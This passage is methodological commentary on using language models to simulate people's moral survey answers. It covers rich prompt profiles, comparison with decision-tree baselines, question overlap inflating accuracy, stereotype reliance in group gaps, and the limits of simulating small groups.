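Adding a person's own moral answers to the prompt changes the model's task. Suppose we want to know what a conservative woman thinks about euthanasia, and the prompt includes her views on abortion, divorce and the death penalty. The model then has to predict how people with those views usually judge euthanasia, rather than how conservatives do.

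In Park and colleagues' study, decision trees, a statistical method, used demographics and other survey answers to match 72.6% of the participants' answers, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys. The trees had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, but Claude had not. Unlike the trees, Claude can attempt a question nobody has answered yet, which is where simulation is most useful.

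Accuracy also depends on how closely the information in the prompt relates to the question. Miranda and Balbi's moral profiles included people's views on deporting children, which reveal a lot about their views on refugees. Park and colleagues removed questions that largely repeated others or the interview, but some overlap in subject is unavoidable, and without it the extra information might not help much. A fair report would therefore show how accuracy falls as the known answers become less related to the new question.

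Accurate between-group gaps also mean less in this setting. If the conservatives in a sample are stricter about divorce, and the prompts contain their related views, the simulated conservatives will be stricter too, even if nobody tells the model their politics, because the gap comes from the human data. A researcher could test what the label contributes by removing it, or by attaching the label "liberal" to a conservative's answers. If the simulated judgments followed the label and not the person's stated views, the model would still be relying on a stereotype.

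Using rich profiles also removes the main attraction of simulating small groups, the unlimited supply of respondents. A model given interviews with ten members of a religious minority could predict how those ten would answer new questions, but a researcher who wants to know how much the group's members disagree with each other about divorce would still have to interview more of them.
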